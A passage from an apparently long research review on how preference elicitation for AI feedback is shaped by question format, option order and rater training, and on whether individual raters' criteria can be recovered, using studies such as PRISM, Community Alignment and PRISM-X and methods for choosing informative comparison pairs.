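| Selling prices, real money | 32.1% | 4.8% |

Random mistakes would not favour one direction so heavily. Indifference is an unlikely explanation too, because students in the first experiment reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed them.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that flawed experiments had produced the preference reversals. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they said they had designed their own experiments "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". According to Slovic, they worked from a list of thirteen objections and possible flaws. The reversals persisted even though Grether and Plott paid people according to their decisions, let them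 say they were indifferent, controlled for the order of the tasks, and had economists run the sessions in case psychologists made people behave oddly.

Later researchers had more success in reducing reversals with markets in which people traded repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency. Slovic says two such studies eliminated reversals, although Collins and James (2015) say one of them, by Cox and Grether, only made reversals less frequent.

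A reversal could come from preferences that form a cycle. To check, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (*The causes of preference reversal*, 1990) also had people choose between each bet and a fixed sum of cash. Suppose someone chooses the safer bet over the long shot, but prices the safer bet at $3 and the long shot at $6. If she would take the long shot over $5 in cash, and $5 over the safer bet, her choices form a cycle. If she would take $5 over the long shot, there is no cycle, and her $6 price was too high given her own choices. Slovic reports that only 10% of the reversals were cycles. Overpricing of the long shot accounted for nearly two thirds.

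The researchers attribute the reversals to people focusing more on the dollar amounts in a question when they have to answer in dollars. People start from the prize and adjust downwards, usually by too little. When the prizes were non-monetary, such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners, the share of reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

Asking people to choose introduces a bias of its own, seemingly towards the option that is better on the most important attribute. Slovic describes a study of two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When people had to choose, 67% picked the one that saved more lives. Other people saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled it in to make the two equally good. Their numbers implied that only 4% would have picked the programme that saved more lives. Part of the reason seems to be that a choice based on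 the most important attribute is easy to justify, whereas filling in a number makes people work out a trade-off.

An analyst might therefore get two different answers about how much the editor minds hedging. If plainness is her most important criterion, her choices may imply that removing one hedged claim is worth twenty extra words. If asked directly how many extra words she would accept, she might say eight. The difference between choosing and matching would be enough to explain the gap, even if she knows her own preferences well.

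### Constructed preferences and biased measurements

Slovic defends the view that people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. He quotes Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler, who compared this to a baseball umpire saying of pitches, "They ain't nothing till I call them." On the opposing view, a preference exists before anyone measures it, as body temperature does, and a faulty measurement can misread it.

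If people have stable preferences and the questions are biased, correcting the biases should make different methods agree. The order in which the analyst corrects the methods should not matter, and thought, practice and incentives should all lead people towards the same ranking. If people instead construct their preferences as they answer, practice may still make them consistent, but the ranking they settle on could depend on the questions they practised with. In that case, wording and format should also have the largest effects when options are unfamiliar or complicated, because people have few earlier judgements to draw on.

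Grether and Plott's result favours construction, since incentives should have reduced simple lapses of attention. The market experiments are harder to interpret because traders may have either discovered what they had wanted all along or learned to avoid an expensive inconsistency. To separate these explanations, a researcher could have one group practise choosing and another practise pricing, then check whether both end up with the same ranking.

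Slovic applies his claim that people construct preferences to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as surgical treatments. People don't need to construct simple, familiar preferences, such as a dislike of burnt toast. The editor might have a firm preference for short summaries, formed over years of cutting copy, but no settled view on how a chatbot should discuss a contested vote. Shankar and colleagues saw criteria drift in people grading AI outputs, which fits construction better than error in measuring a fixed preference. A constructed answer can still carry information, though Ghafouri and colleagues expect it to transfer poorly to new contexts.

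The two views give different advice about designing questions. If preferences already exist, the best question disturbs them least. If people construct them, every question helps shape the answer, even a bare "Which is better?", and the designer has to decide what raters should consider. Slovic quotes advice that designers of surveys on the value of the environment should work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects".

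### Options judged together and apart

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, kept the response format the same and changed only whether people saw two options together or only one. He asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered to pay more for the larger one. Among students who saw only one, those shown the smaller, undamaged dictionary offered more.

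Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to judge without a comparison. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect. Seeing both dictionaries lets students judge the number of entries, so they give it more weight.

He tested this with 112 students who set a salary for a programmer. One candidate had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 programs in an invented computer language called KY. The other had an average of 3.0 and had written 70. The students knew the grading scale from their own university but didn't know how many KY programs made someone experienced. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated their ability to judge the grades at 3.7 and the experience at 2.1. As predicted, students who saw both candidates offered more to the experienced one, while among students who saw only one candidate,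 the one with better grades got higher offers.

In each study, one half of the reversal was weak by itself. The difference between the dictionaries seen alone could easily have been due to chance, and so could the difference between the programmers seen together. But in both studies, the shift between seeing the options alone and seeing them together was far too large to be due to chance. Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein later reviewed many other studies with similar reversals.

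Raters who compare two AI responses are in the position of the students who saw both dictionaries, while most users see one response at a time. Suppose summary A gives two exact figures and summary B gives three. Side by side, the editor can see that A leaves out the cost of the tram line. A reader of the published digest would probably not notice, because nothing on the page shows that a figure is missing. A model fitted to the editor's choices could assign substantial weight to detail that has no effect on how satisfied readers are. It could also assign too little weight to something that readers notice immediately, such as a clumsy opening sentence.

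The comparison can still be right. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of crockery judged a set of 24 intact pieces more favourably than a set with 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones, although the larger set contained the same 24. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one, and they were surely right. Similarly, readers may need the cost of the tram line even if they never notice it is missing. But if the editor picks A because it is three words shorter, the comparison has led the editor to give weight to a difference that no reader could detect and that hardly matters in use.

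An analyst can find such dimensions by having some people judge single summaries and others judge pairs. If a dimension affects only the judgments of pairs, the choices don't show whether the comparison revealed a real fault or exaggerated a trivial difference, so someone has to decide.

### Format and order in AI feedback

AI developers collect both ratings, in which people score each response, and rankings, in which they say which of two responses is better. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared the two formats on the same responses by converting the ratings into rankings. People ranked the two responses as equal in 30.9% of cases and gave them equal ratings in 40.8%. When either format produced a winner, the other usually produced the same one, but there were enough conflicts that the paper warned that the choice of format could significantly change the resulting AI system.

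Some of the extra ties may occur because a rater slightly prefers one good response to another but the scale has no step between them. In that case the ranking adds information. But a forced or encouraged choice can also turn a difference the rater would normally ignore into a preference, so more ties in one format don't show which format is better.

The wording of the responses can mislead a judge even when the question is neutral. Suppose summary A says, wrongly, "The council approved the tram line, 8 to 1," and summary B says that the vote "appears to have been 7 to 2". An editor without the minutes can see which summary is plainer but not which is accurate. If she takes a confident tone as a sign of accuracy, she will pick A, and a reward model trained on many such choices could learn to reward confident errors. A researcher could measure this risk by giving one group a confident version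 of a false summary and another group a hedged version, then counting how many people in each group find the error.

The order of the options affects language models as well as people. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two outcomes by answering only "A" or "B". When the choice was between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It chose $10,000 over the car in either order, and it chose the car over $1,000.

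Mazeika and colleagues propose that a model which always answers "A", whichever option is listed first, is expressing indifference in the only way the format allows. Across many models, counting these answers as a 50% split made the fitted scores better at predicting other choices. When the models had no clear favourite, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Order effects were rarer in larger models.

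The pattern is also what a simple bias would produce. Suppose a model adds a fixed bonus b to whichever option comes first:

P(first option preferred) = σ(r(first) − r(second) + b)

If b is 3 and the options are equally good, the model picks whichever comes first 95% of the time. If one option is six points better, the model picks it at least 95% of the time wherever it appears. The bonus decides close cases but hardly affects the others, as with the car and the money. The formula has no term for indifference.

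The difference matters for weak preferences. If one option is better by one point, the model would pick it 73% of the time without the bonus. With the bonus, the model picks it 98% of the time when it comes first and 12% when it comes second. Averaging the two orders gives 55%, which makes a real preference look almost like a tie. An analyst who uses a language model as a judge should show it each pair in both orders, as Mazeika and colleagues did, but estimate b from the answers instead of only averaging them.

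In the same research, GPT-4o's fitted scores were much the same whether the question was "Which option do you prefer?" or "Which of these choices would you select?" Neither wording suggests a particular criterion, but a question that does can change what people choose.

### Changing the answers to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's choices fit a formula, while analysts usually do the reverse. The researchers first taught participants how a vehicle scores points as it moves around a grid. Each move loses a point, a coin earns one and reaching the goal earns 50. Participants then watched the vehicle move and said which of two short paths they preferred.

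Even people who agree on the scoring can compare paths in different ways. Suppose the vehicle starts ten moves from the goal. It can make three moves away from the goal and collect three coins, for a total of 0 points, or make three moves towards the goal, for a total of −3. People who judge by points earned on the path prefer the one with the coins. But after taking it, the vehicle can finish with a total of at most 37 points, compared with 40 after the direct path, so people who judge by the quality of the decisions prefer the direct path. The gap is three points either way, so the usual formula predicts that 95% of people will choose the coins if they judge by points earned, and that 95% will choose the direct path if they judge by decisions.

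Most methods assume that people judge by points earned. If people actually judge by decisions, they will reject the path with the coins, and a program using one of these methods may infer that they dislike coins.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to move people towards each way of judging. They showed the relevant number beside each path, taught people to calculate it, or changed only the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The alternatives were "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

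| What the researchers changed | People in each group | Clear shift towards points earned | Clear shift towards quality of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the figure for each path | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate and use it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught it in one game, then tested in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changed the question | 9 | Yes, but small | No |

Showing the figure is only a proof of concept, because it requires knowing the scores that the program is supposed to learn. Teaching is more practical but tiring, and the researchers suspect that fatigue explains the failure in the second game. Even without teaching, people in that game also judged largely by decisions, which left less room for a shift.

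Changing the question takes almost no effort, but the effects are hard to predict. In another version of the game, tunnels sent the vehicle to random places, so a good decision could turn out badly. The researchers asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping that people would consider where the vehicle ended up as well as the points. Instead, the answers shifted significantly towards reflecting the quality of the decisions.

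The researchers taught some people to judge by points earned. These people followed that rule much more closely than the control group, but the program learned a worse set of scores from their choices. The researchers attribute this to an identifiability problem.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change only how people express their preferences, not the underlying scores. This is plausible in the game, where participants had learned the scoring beforehand and the researchers could check the result against it. Raters of AI text have no such scoring. If a developer trains the editor to count hedged claims and subtract two points for each, her choices will fit an additive model well, but the weight of −2 will have come from the developer. She might have followed a lexicographic rule before the training, or no rule at all, so the better fit would not be evidence that the model describes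 her own criteria.

Other changes are easier to defend. Showing the editor's summaries in random order helps keep a preference for one position from being mistaken for one of her criteria. Asking "Which summary would you publish in the digest?" instead of "Which is better?" changes what she is judging, but the answer may be closer to what the developer needs to know. Raters' answers also depend on what they think the answers will be used for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier findings that people sometimes override their own judgement when they think they are teaching a system how to behave.

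One test is whether the editor would accept the change after seeing both sets of answers. Another is whether the criteria inferred from the new question predict her unprompted choices a month later. If they predict only her answers to the question she was trained on, the training has probably taught her a task without revealing much about what she wants from a summary.

Developers could also ask more than one question and keep the answers separate. In a lottery example from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, winning is a better outcome than losing, but buying a ticket is still a bad decision. An editor could similarly say which summary she enjoyed reading and which she would trust without time to check it. If she enjoyed the plain summary but would trust the hedged one, her answers do not conflict, and pooling them would lose the reason they differ.

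## Whether one person's criteria can be recovered

A developer who has settled on a question can collect an editor's answers for weeks and fit weights to them. Whether the weights are any use depends on three separate claims:

- People differ stably in their weights. The editor minds hedging more than most raters do, and still will next month.
- An analyst can estimate one person's weights from a realistic number of choices.
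- The estimate predicts that person's next choice better than the average rater's weights would.

Even if a person has a lasting criterion, it may not be measurable from the available choices, or measuring it may not improve predictions. For example, an editor could have a lasting dislike of hedging that 20 choices are too few to measure. Even an accurate measurement might barely improve predictions of her choices if few new pairs differ in hedging, or if most raters dislike it nearly as much as she does.

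### What participants rewarded in PRISM

Chen and colleagues tested all three claims on the PRISM data, using 1,396 participants' ratings of 29,347 replies. The median participant had six conversations. They compared ratings only when the same person had rated replies to the same prompt, so that a generous rater or an easy prompt could not distort the results.

The researchers computed twelve features of each reply. Seven were meant to match qualities that participants had rated for importance in an earlier survey. For example, the researchers counted numbers and capitalised words to match "factual and informative". The survey had not mentioned the other five features, which included length, lists and refusals.

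Length had the strongest association with ratings, even though the models had instructions to keep replies to 50 words. A reply one standard deviation longer than competing replies scored 5.56 points higher on the 100-point scale, after allowing for the other features, the model that wrote it and its position on the screen. Ratings were 3.69 points higher for relevance to the prompt, 1.93 higher for lists and headings, and 2.14 lower for refusals. Cautious wording made almost no difference.

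These are correlations, and longer replies may have been better in ways the twelve features missed. But a weaker form of the association (1.84 points) also appeared later in the conversations, when participants compared two replies from the same model.

### What participants had said they wanted

Chen and colleagues then checked whether people who gave a quality higher priority also gave more weight to its text measure. On average, when priority was one standard deviation higher, the weight was only 0.09 points higher, with a standard error of 0.08, so the true difference could easily be zero.

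The low figure of 0.09 could mean that people don't know what they want, but the text measures were also poor. The count of numbers and capitalised words hardly tracked whether participants found a reply factual, and length tracked it better. The researchers therefore replaced these measures with scores based on how strong other participants had judged each model to be on each quality. The figure rose to 0.93. When they paired each priority with the scores for a different quality, it averaged −0.06, so participants were not just favouring models that were good at everything.

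People who say they want factual replies therefore tend to favour models that other people find factual. Part of the improvement may come from averaging over many raters, which makes the scores less noisy than a measure of a single reply. The result does little to help a developer decide how long replies should be.

Participants' own comments were more helpful on that point. They could write feedback after each conversation, and the researchers used a set of rules to find requests for shorter or longer replies. The rules found requests for shorter replies from 7% of participants and for longer replies from 24%, but missed roughly four fifths of such requests. People who asked for shorter replies in their other conversations gave length less weight. The researchers estimated that someone who asked for shorter replies every time would have a length weight about six points lower than someone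 who never mentioned length, enough to cancel the average weight of 5.56.

The link was weaker but still clear when the researchers counted only requests from earlier conversations. It disappeared for requests in the same conversation, perhaps because a complaint about length often applies to all the replies on the screen. How participants prioritized the surveyed qualities relative to each other added no detectable information about their length weights. One "too wordy" from the editor in a comment box would probably reveal more about her weight on length than her whole survey.

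### Stable differences that are hard to measure

To test whether people differ stably, Chen and colleagues separated the variation in weights between people from the variation across each person's conversations. They found stable differences on five of the twelve features, with the largest on length. The average weight on length was 0.23, and the standard deviation between people was 0.17. If the weights follow a normal curve, about 9% of participants would prefer the shorter of two otherwise similar replies, as the editor would.

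The researchers tested the method on simulated data in which people had no stable differences. The largest false signal it produced was less than a tenth the size of the signal for length in the real data. A second method, which made fewer assumptions, was too imprecise to confirm the result for length. The evidence is therefore good but depends on the statistical model.

Estimates for individuals were far worse. The researchers randomly split each participant's conversations in two, estimated the weights from each half and compared them. Accurate estimates would have agreed closely, but the average correlation was 0.02.

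People could have stable weights and still produce correlations this low. When the researchers simulated people whose weights differed stably by the estimated amounts, the correlations were only 0.006 to 0.044. Doubling the differences produced correlations of at most 0.13. Half of a typical participant's data is three conversations, or about eleven ratings, which is too few to estimate a dozen weights.

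The Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how reliability grows with the amount of data, gives a rough idea of how much would be enough:

r_n = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here r is the correlation between estimates from two sets of data, and r_n is the correlation if each set were n times as large. The simulated correlation for length was 0.044. Raising it to 0.5 requires an n of about 22, or roughly 65 conversations in each half instead of three. A better estimation method might need fewer.

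The reasons participants gave for their choices were much more stable, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.76 between halves. Some of that stability came from people who rated every reason highly, and a person can also give the same wrong reason every time.

### How much a perfect estimate would help

Chen and colleagues next predicted which of two replies a participant would rate higher, in conversations they had left out of the fitting. A model with the same weights for everyone was right 65.8% of the time. They then added different kinds of information to it:

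| What the researchers added | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Stated priorities, applied to text measures | −0.23 |
| Stated priorities, applied to others' views of each model | +0.02 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Personal weights fitted to the person's other conversations | −0.02 |
| The person's liking for particular models | +0.13 |
| The person's comments in other conversations | +0.13 |
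| A more flexible shared model, with no personal information | +1.11 |

A gain of 0.13 points is one more correct prediction in about 770 pairs. Among the personal sources, only the comments produced a gain with a margin of error that excluded zero, and with a dozen sources tested, one such gain could be due to chance. Adding demographics and experience made predictions clearly worse. Personal weights slightly improved predictions of the ratings themselves but didn't change which reply scored higher.

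Poor estimates are one reason for these small gains, but even perfect ones would have limited value. If differences in ratings follow a normal curve, the share of pairs that a model orders correctly is

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

where ρ is the correlation between the predicted and actual differences. The shared features, together with the identity of the model and the position on the screen, explain 25.6% of the variation in ratings within a conversation. That makes ρ about 0.51 and the predicted accuracy 67%, close to the 65.8% that the researchers observed. Knowing everyone's exact weight on length would explain a further 0.17², or 2.9%, of the variation, and accuracy would rise to 68%.

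So perfect knowledge of people's taste in length would add about one point, roughly as much as the better shared model did. The weight people give to length varies a lot relative to the average weight, but length is only one of many influences on a rating. Someone like the editor would gain much more than one point from a correct weight, because a shared model that favours long replies would keep making the same mistake with her.

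### Searching for personal tastes in embeddings

Chen and colleagues chose their features in advance and may have missed the ones on which people differ. Low-rank models avoid this problem by learning their dimensions from embeddings. Bose and colleagues concluded that their version, LoRe, predicted new users' choices better than the methods they compared it with, but a formatting bug had affected their accuracy figures.

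Eldagla and colleagues fixed the bug and retested LoRe on 200 Community Alignment raters with a median of 225 pairs each. With five or more columns, LoRe got 99.5% of its training pairs right but only 61% of new ones, compared with 64% for the ready-made reward model that supplied the embeddings. LoRe had largely memorised the training pairs. With a single column, it had less room to memorise and nearly matched the ready-made model.

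The researchers' own method, Reward Basis Decomposition, reached 67% accuracy, but the improvement came entirely from the part all raters shared. Setting everyone's personal part to zero changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Personal weights did not help even for the 37 raters with at least 250 pairs, or when the researchers removed the penalty that keeps those weights small. For 60 raters the model had not seen, weights fitted to five pairs did about a point worse than assuming the person was average. Weights fitted to 50 pairs still brought no improvement.

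A result like this could mean that the method cannot find personal tastes at all. To check, the researchers created 60 artificial raters with conflicting tastes, who all judged responses from the same pool. One shared direction predicted 52% of their choices, while a direction fitted to each rater predicted 91%. The researchers also split participants in the real PRISM data into two groups and altered the data so that the groups had opposite preferences along one direction in the embeddings. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, with only 15 pairs per person.

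The method can therefore find strong tastes that split people into opposing camps. The editor's dislike of hedging might be much weaker, or might not correspond to a single direction in the embeddings. Eldagla and colleagues accept that their result does not rule out such preferences. Predicting choices is also easier than identifying people. Even with artificial raters, the method matched only about half of them to their own planted direction rather than another rater's.

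The 225 pairs per rater also contain less information than 225 independent comparisons would, because they probably come from about 75 choices that each produced three pairs.

### A personal weight that did help

Movva and colleagues found a small gain from personal weights in the same dataset. They first estimated how much raters varied in the weight they gave each readable feature. Raters differed most, by a wide margin, over paragraphs versus lists. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. The researchers then gave each frequent rater a personal weight on this feature and kept everything else the same for all raters.

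| | Eldagla and colleagues | Movva and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 200 raters with at least 50 pairs | Raters with at least 100 judgements |
| What varies by person | 1 to 20 weights on unnamed directions | One weight, on paragraphs against lists |
| Personal data used for fitting | About 135 pairs for a typical rater | Up to 16 conversations |
| Baseline | A shared direction in the embeddings | Shared weights on readable features |
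| Gain on new choices | None measurable in accuracy | Up to 1.1% in AUC |

The results are compatible. Movva and colleagues had to estimate only one number for each person, and their method started from the average and moved away from it only as far as that person's choices justified. Eldagla and colleagues had to find the directions along which people differ and estimate each person's weights on them at the same time, so their method could miss a modest difference in people's preferences about lists.

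On Community Alignment, the readable features had an AUC of 0.687, compared with 0.769 for a black-box reward model. Adding the personal weight closed only about an eighth of that gap. The researchers did not test whether the weight would also improve the reward model, but some of the gain should remain, because a model shared across people cannot account for which of them prefer paragraphs.

The researchers also seem to have picked the feature using choices by some of the people they later tested, which would inflate the result. The bias is probably small, since raters differed almost twice as much on this feature as on any other. The researchers say the dataset has too few judgements per person to estimate personal weights on many features at once.

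### The same people two years later

All these studies predict choices that people had already made. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead brought back 530 of PRISM's participants in 2025 to judge new replies from models trained on their old ratings. They trained one version of a small Llama model on everyone's ratings together, and another that also learned a short code for each participant, built from shared components much as in a low-rank model. Each participant wrote a prompt and saw replies from both versions, the original model, and a model given a written description of that participant, without knowing which was which.

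| Model | How often participants liked its first reply best |
|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's ratings, with a personal code | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% |
| Original model | 22.0% |
| Given a description of the participant | 17.7% |

These results imply that participants choosing between the two trained versions would pick the personal one about 53% of the time. The difference was borderline significant. After a longer conversation, participants were not reliably more likely to rank the personal version first, though they rated it 1.5 points higher out of 100. Training on everyone's ratings raised ratings by 4.3 points.

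Length explains much of the advantage over the two untrained models. Both trained versions wrote longer replies, and an extra 100 characters multiplied the odds that participants would pick a reply by 1.57. But the two trained versions' first replies were equally long, about 355 characters on average, so length does not explain the margin between them. A little of what people's 2023 ratings revealed about them as individuals seems to have lasted.

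Kirk and colleagues suggest that the margin might understate how much people differ, because people who want different things may also write different prompts, and a shared model can learn which replies suit which prompts. If the editor always types terse requests, a model trained on everyone might give her terse replies without any information about who she is.

The researchers also showed participants their own 2023 statements about how an AI system should behave, and 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. This is evidence that their stated priorities were stable, and weaker evidence that their weights were. However, it is easy to agree with one's own words, and nearly half of the participants made changes when offered the chance.

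Some studies, including that of Shenfeld and colleagues, use language models to simulate users. Kirk and colleagues tested how well GPT-4o could predict people's preferences by giving it each participant's profile and the conversations that participant had judged. It picked the participant's favourite of the four models 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Yet its overall ranking of the four models was almost the same as people's. Simulated users may therefore be adequate for comparing models but a poor test of whether a method has learned what one person wants.

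### Taste in fiction

Personal criteria are especially likely to matter in fiction. In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) had 60 readers each judge 100 pairs of short passages from novels, poems, amateur stories and AI-generated texts. The three readers who judged each pair agreed only slightly more than chance would predict. The researchers trained a separate model on 90 of each reader's choices and report that these models predicted the remaining ten with 75.8% accuracy. With only 15 training choices, accuracy was about 70%.

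These figures are too high because the researchers trained each model for ten rounds and reported the round that did best on the test pairs. If ten people each guessed ten choices by tossing a coin, the best of them would average 74% correct. Successive rounds of training resemble one another, so they offer fewer chances for a lucky result, but the true accuracy could still be well below 75.8%. Logistic regression, which involved no such selection, reached 62%.

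It is also unclear how much of that 62% reflects personal taste. Chung and colleagues report 67.7% for a model of collective taste, but that model predicted majority verdicts rather than one reader's choices. A more useful comparison is a model that started from shared weights and adjusted them slightly using a reader's survey answers. It was right 63% of the time for readers whose choices it had never seen. Logistic regression trained on ninety of a reader's own choices therefore predicted no better than a model that used other people's choices and a questionnaire, so the personal models had probably learned a good deal of shared taste.

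Chung and colleagues conclude that stated preferences were of limited use, but their tests put stated preferences at a disadvantage. In one, they added the survey answers to a logistic regression as extra columns. A reader's answers are the same whichever passage is better, so in a model that only adds up its inputs, they cannot change the weight given to suspense or imagery for that reader. In another, the survey answers seemed to lower accuracy from 76% to 54%, but the 54% came from much larger test sets, where choosing the best round raises accuracy less.

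*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) gives some evidence that differences between readers are systematic. It fitted weights on textual features separately for each reader, then sorted the readers into two groups by their weights. Most general readers fell into one group and most critics and experts into the other. But the general readers came from different datasets than the critics and experts, so the weights may partly reflect differences in the texts they read.

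### Why personal information adds so little

Simulations by Chen and colleagues show that a shortage of choices is part of the problem in PRISM. It is a weaker explanation for Community Alignment, where personal weights did not help even the raters with the most pairs. If too few choices were the only problem, the gain from personal weights should grow as people make more choices. Movva and colleagues found such growth for a single feature, up to 16 conversations, but Eldagla and colleagues found none for many directions at once.

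The paired responses may also differ too little in the features on which people's preferences differ. PRISM's limit of 50 words narrowed the differences in length, the feature on which its participants' weights varied most. If replies varied twice as much in length and people kept the same weights, the differences between their weights would explain four times as much variation in ratings. In Community Alignment, one model wrote all four responses in a fairly consistent style, so raters had fewer chances to show which styles they preferred. No study here has tested this explanation by giving the same people a second, more varied set of pairs.

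When the analyst measured something other than what people noticed, poor features are a likely cause of failure to recover a person's criteria. Embeddings capture more detail, but most models that use them don't allow for an ideal point, such as a preference for summaries of about 20 words. Giving each feature a single weight per person also ignores context. Chen and colleagues found that, for most features, weights varied at least as much between one person's conversations as between people.

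The remaining possibility is that real differences between people are small. For the average rater and pair, they do seem small compared with everything else that affects a choice, including chance. No method can predict people's choices much more accurately than people repeat them, and in PRISM-X, participants ranked their highest-rated model first only 69% of the time, although they gave both answers about the same conversations.

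But the average difference can be small even when a few people differ greatly. If about one person in eleven prefers shorter replies, shared weights will predict the other ten people's preferences reasonably well but will repeatedly get the eleventh's preference about length wrong. Average accuracy over all raters is a poor way to tell whether the editor is that person.

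## Choosing the questions and letting people correct the result

Hundreds of ordinary comparisons might not reveal that an editor is the one rater in eleven who prefers shorter replies, because few of the pairs would test that preference well. An analyst can find out sooner by choosing the pairs more carefully and asking the editor for more than a choice between two replies.

### How much a pair can teach

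Suppose the analyst has narrowed the editor's weights on brevity and hedging to two possibilities and considers them equally likely. The weights are either (1, −2), which means she mainly dislikes hedging, or (3, 0), which means she cares only about brevity.

The usual way to choose the next pair is by expected information gain, the amount by which her answer should reduce the analyst's uncertainty on average. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, write it as a difference:

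I = H(Y) − average of H(Y | w)

Here Y is the editor's answer, w stands for her weights, and H measures uncertainty in bits. If she picks one summary with probability p, the uncertainty is −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 when she is equally likely to pick either summary and 0 when her answer is certain. H(Y | w) is the uncertainty that would remain even if the analyst knew her weights, because her choices are partly random.

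When two summaries differ only by one hedged claim, she picks the plainer one 88% of the time if her weights are (1, −2) and 50% of the time if they are (3, 0). Averaging the two, the analyst expects her to pick it 69% of the time, which gives an H(Y) of 0.89 bits. Knowing her weights would leave 0.53 bits of uncertainty about her answer in the first case and 1 bit in the second, or 0.76 on average. The analyst can therefore expect her answer to provide 0.13 bits of information about her weights, the difference between 0.89 and 0.76.

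| How one summary differs from the other | Chance she picks it with weights (1, −2) | Chance with weights (3, 0) | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefer and less hedged | 95% | 95% | 0 bits |
| Briefer | 73% | 95% | 0.07 bits |
| Less hedged | 88% | 50% | 0.13 bits |
| Briefer but more hedged | 27% | 95% | 0.41 bits |

Her answer is most informative when she has to choose between a shorter, hedged summary and a longer, plainer one, and uninformative when one summary is both shorter and less hedged. If she picks the longer, plainer summary, the probability that her weights are (1, −2) rises from 50% to 94%. If she picks the other, it falls from 50% to 22%.

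A pair with an uncertain outcome isn't always informative. If two summaries were identical, the editor would toss a coin to choose between them, whatever her weights. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) starts from the intuition that pairs with nearly equal scores are the most informative. Choosing such pairs works well when the scores are close because large differences cancel out, as between a short, hedged summary and a longer, plain one, but badly when the summaries are nearly the same.

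Nadagouda and colleagues add that people also answer unreliably when two options are too different. They use an ideal-point model in which the noise in judging an option grows with its squared distance from the ideal. Suppose the editor's ideal length is 20 words and the noise is half the squared distance. She picks 20 words over 16 about 98% of the time, but picks 28 over 29, or 4 over 38, only 63% of the time. An analyst who assumed the usual constant noise would favour pairs that are far apart and might get many unreliable answers.

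### What careful selection saves

A program can repeat the calculation after every answer. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) do this in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, using direct questions about criteria, such as how much a user wants humour or formal definitions. Their method, CAPE, first learns from other people's complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. It then asks a new user five questions and predicts the remaining preferences from the answers.

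In tests with simulated users, five adaptive questions did as well as six random ones, so adaptive selection saved one question. Most of CAPE's advantage came from the learned correlations. The researchers also report that CAPE needed between 2.5 and more than 15 times fewer questions than a language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask them. But that model was a weak baseline, because it did worse than giving everyone the average person's preferences without asking anything. On a scale where 0 is a generic answer and 100 is an answer based on the user's full profile, the trained model scored 68.5 on average, the no-question method 75.5, and CAPE 80.8.

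*Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026) presents a method for finding a person's favourite option with as few comparisons as possible. Comparing every pair of 15 options would take 105 judgements. The method starts with enough comparisons to connect all the options, then pairs the current leader with the strongest option it has not yet been compared with, and updates the ranking after each answer. It stops when the leader has a low enough estimated chance of being more than 5% worse than the best option.

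In simulations, stopping this way saved 11% to 36% of the comparisons after the initial set. The answers were ratios, such as "twice as good", which contain more information than a plain choice. The method also isn't designed to infer criteria, so it can stop once one summary is clearly the editor's favourite, even if the reasons for that preference are still unknown.

For an analyst who does want the criteria, the number of questions may matter less than the effort they take. *Beyond Labels* (2026) proposes maximising bits per unit of effort. If the editor takes 20 seconds to answer the question that trades brevity against plainness, its 0.41 bits come to about 0.02 bits per second. A pair that differs only in hedging would yield slightly more bits per second if she could answer it in five seconds. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) multiplies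 the expected information by the chance that the person answers at all, so the result is halved for a hard question that half of people skip.

*VISTA* (2026) chooses the questions whose answers should most help predict particular later answers. This avoids asking about a weight that will never affect a real choice. It stops asking when the best remaining question would provide less than a set fraction of the information the best question offered at the start.

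Some of these savings don't require adapting the questions to anyone's answers. In *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) calculate in advance how often to ask each question so that the largest prediction error is as small as possible. If only one pair in a hundred requires a choice between brevity and plainness, random selection would show it to the editor about once in a hundred questions. A planned set would include it much more often, and every rater could receive the same set, which makes their answers easier to compare.

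The evidence is less encouraging for training language models. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied models that learn directly from choices between their own latest responses. Selecting pairs actively brought almost no improvement over picking them at random, and made each round take about 20 times as long. Active selection did prevent the model from losing general ability in a few fragile cases.

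This is only weak evidence against choosing an editor's questions by information gain. Reward models and language models made the choices, and the aim was to train on a shared standard. The selection method also favoured pairs with the largest predicted difference in score, where the answer is often already clear.

### When the analyst's model is wrong

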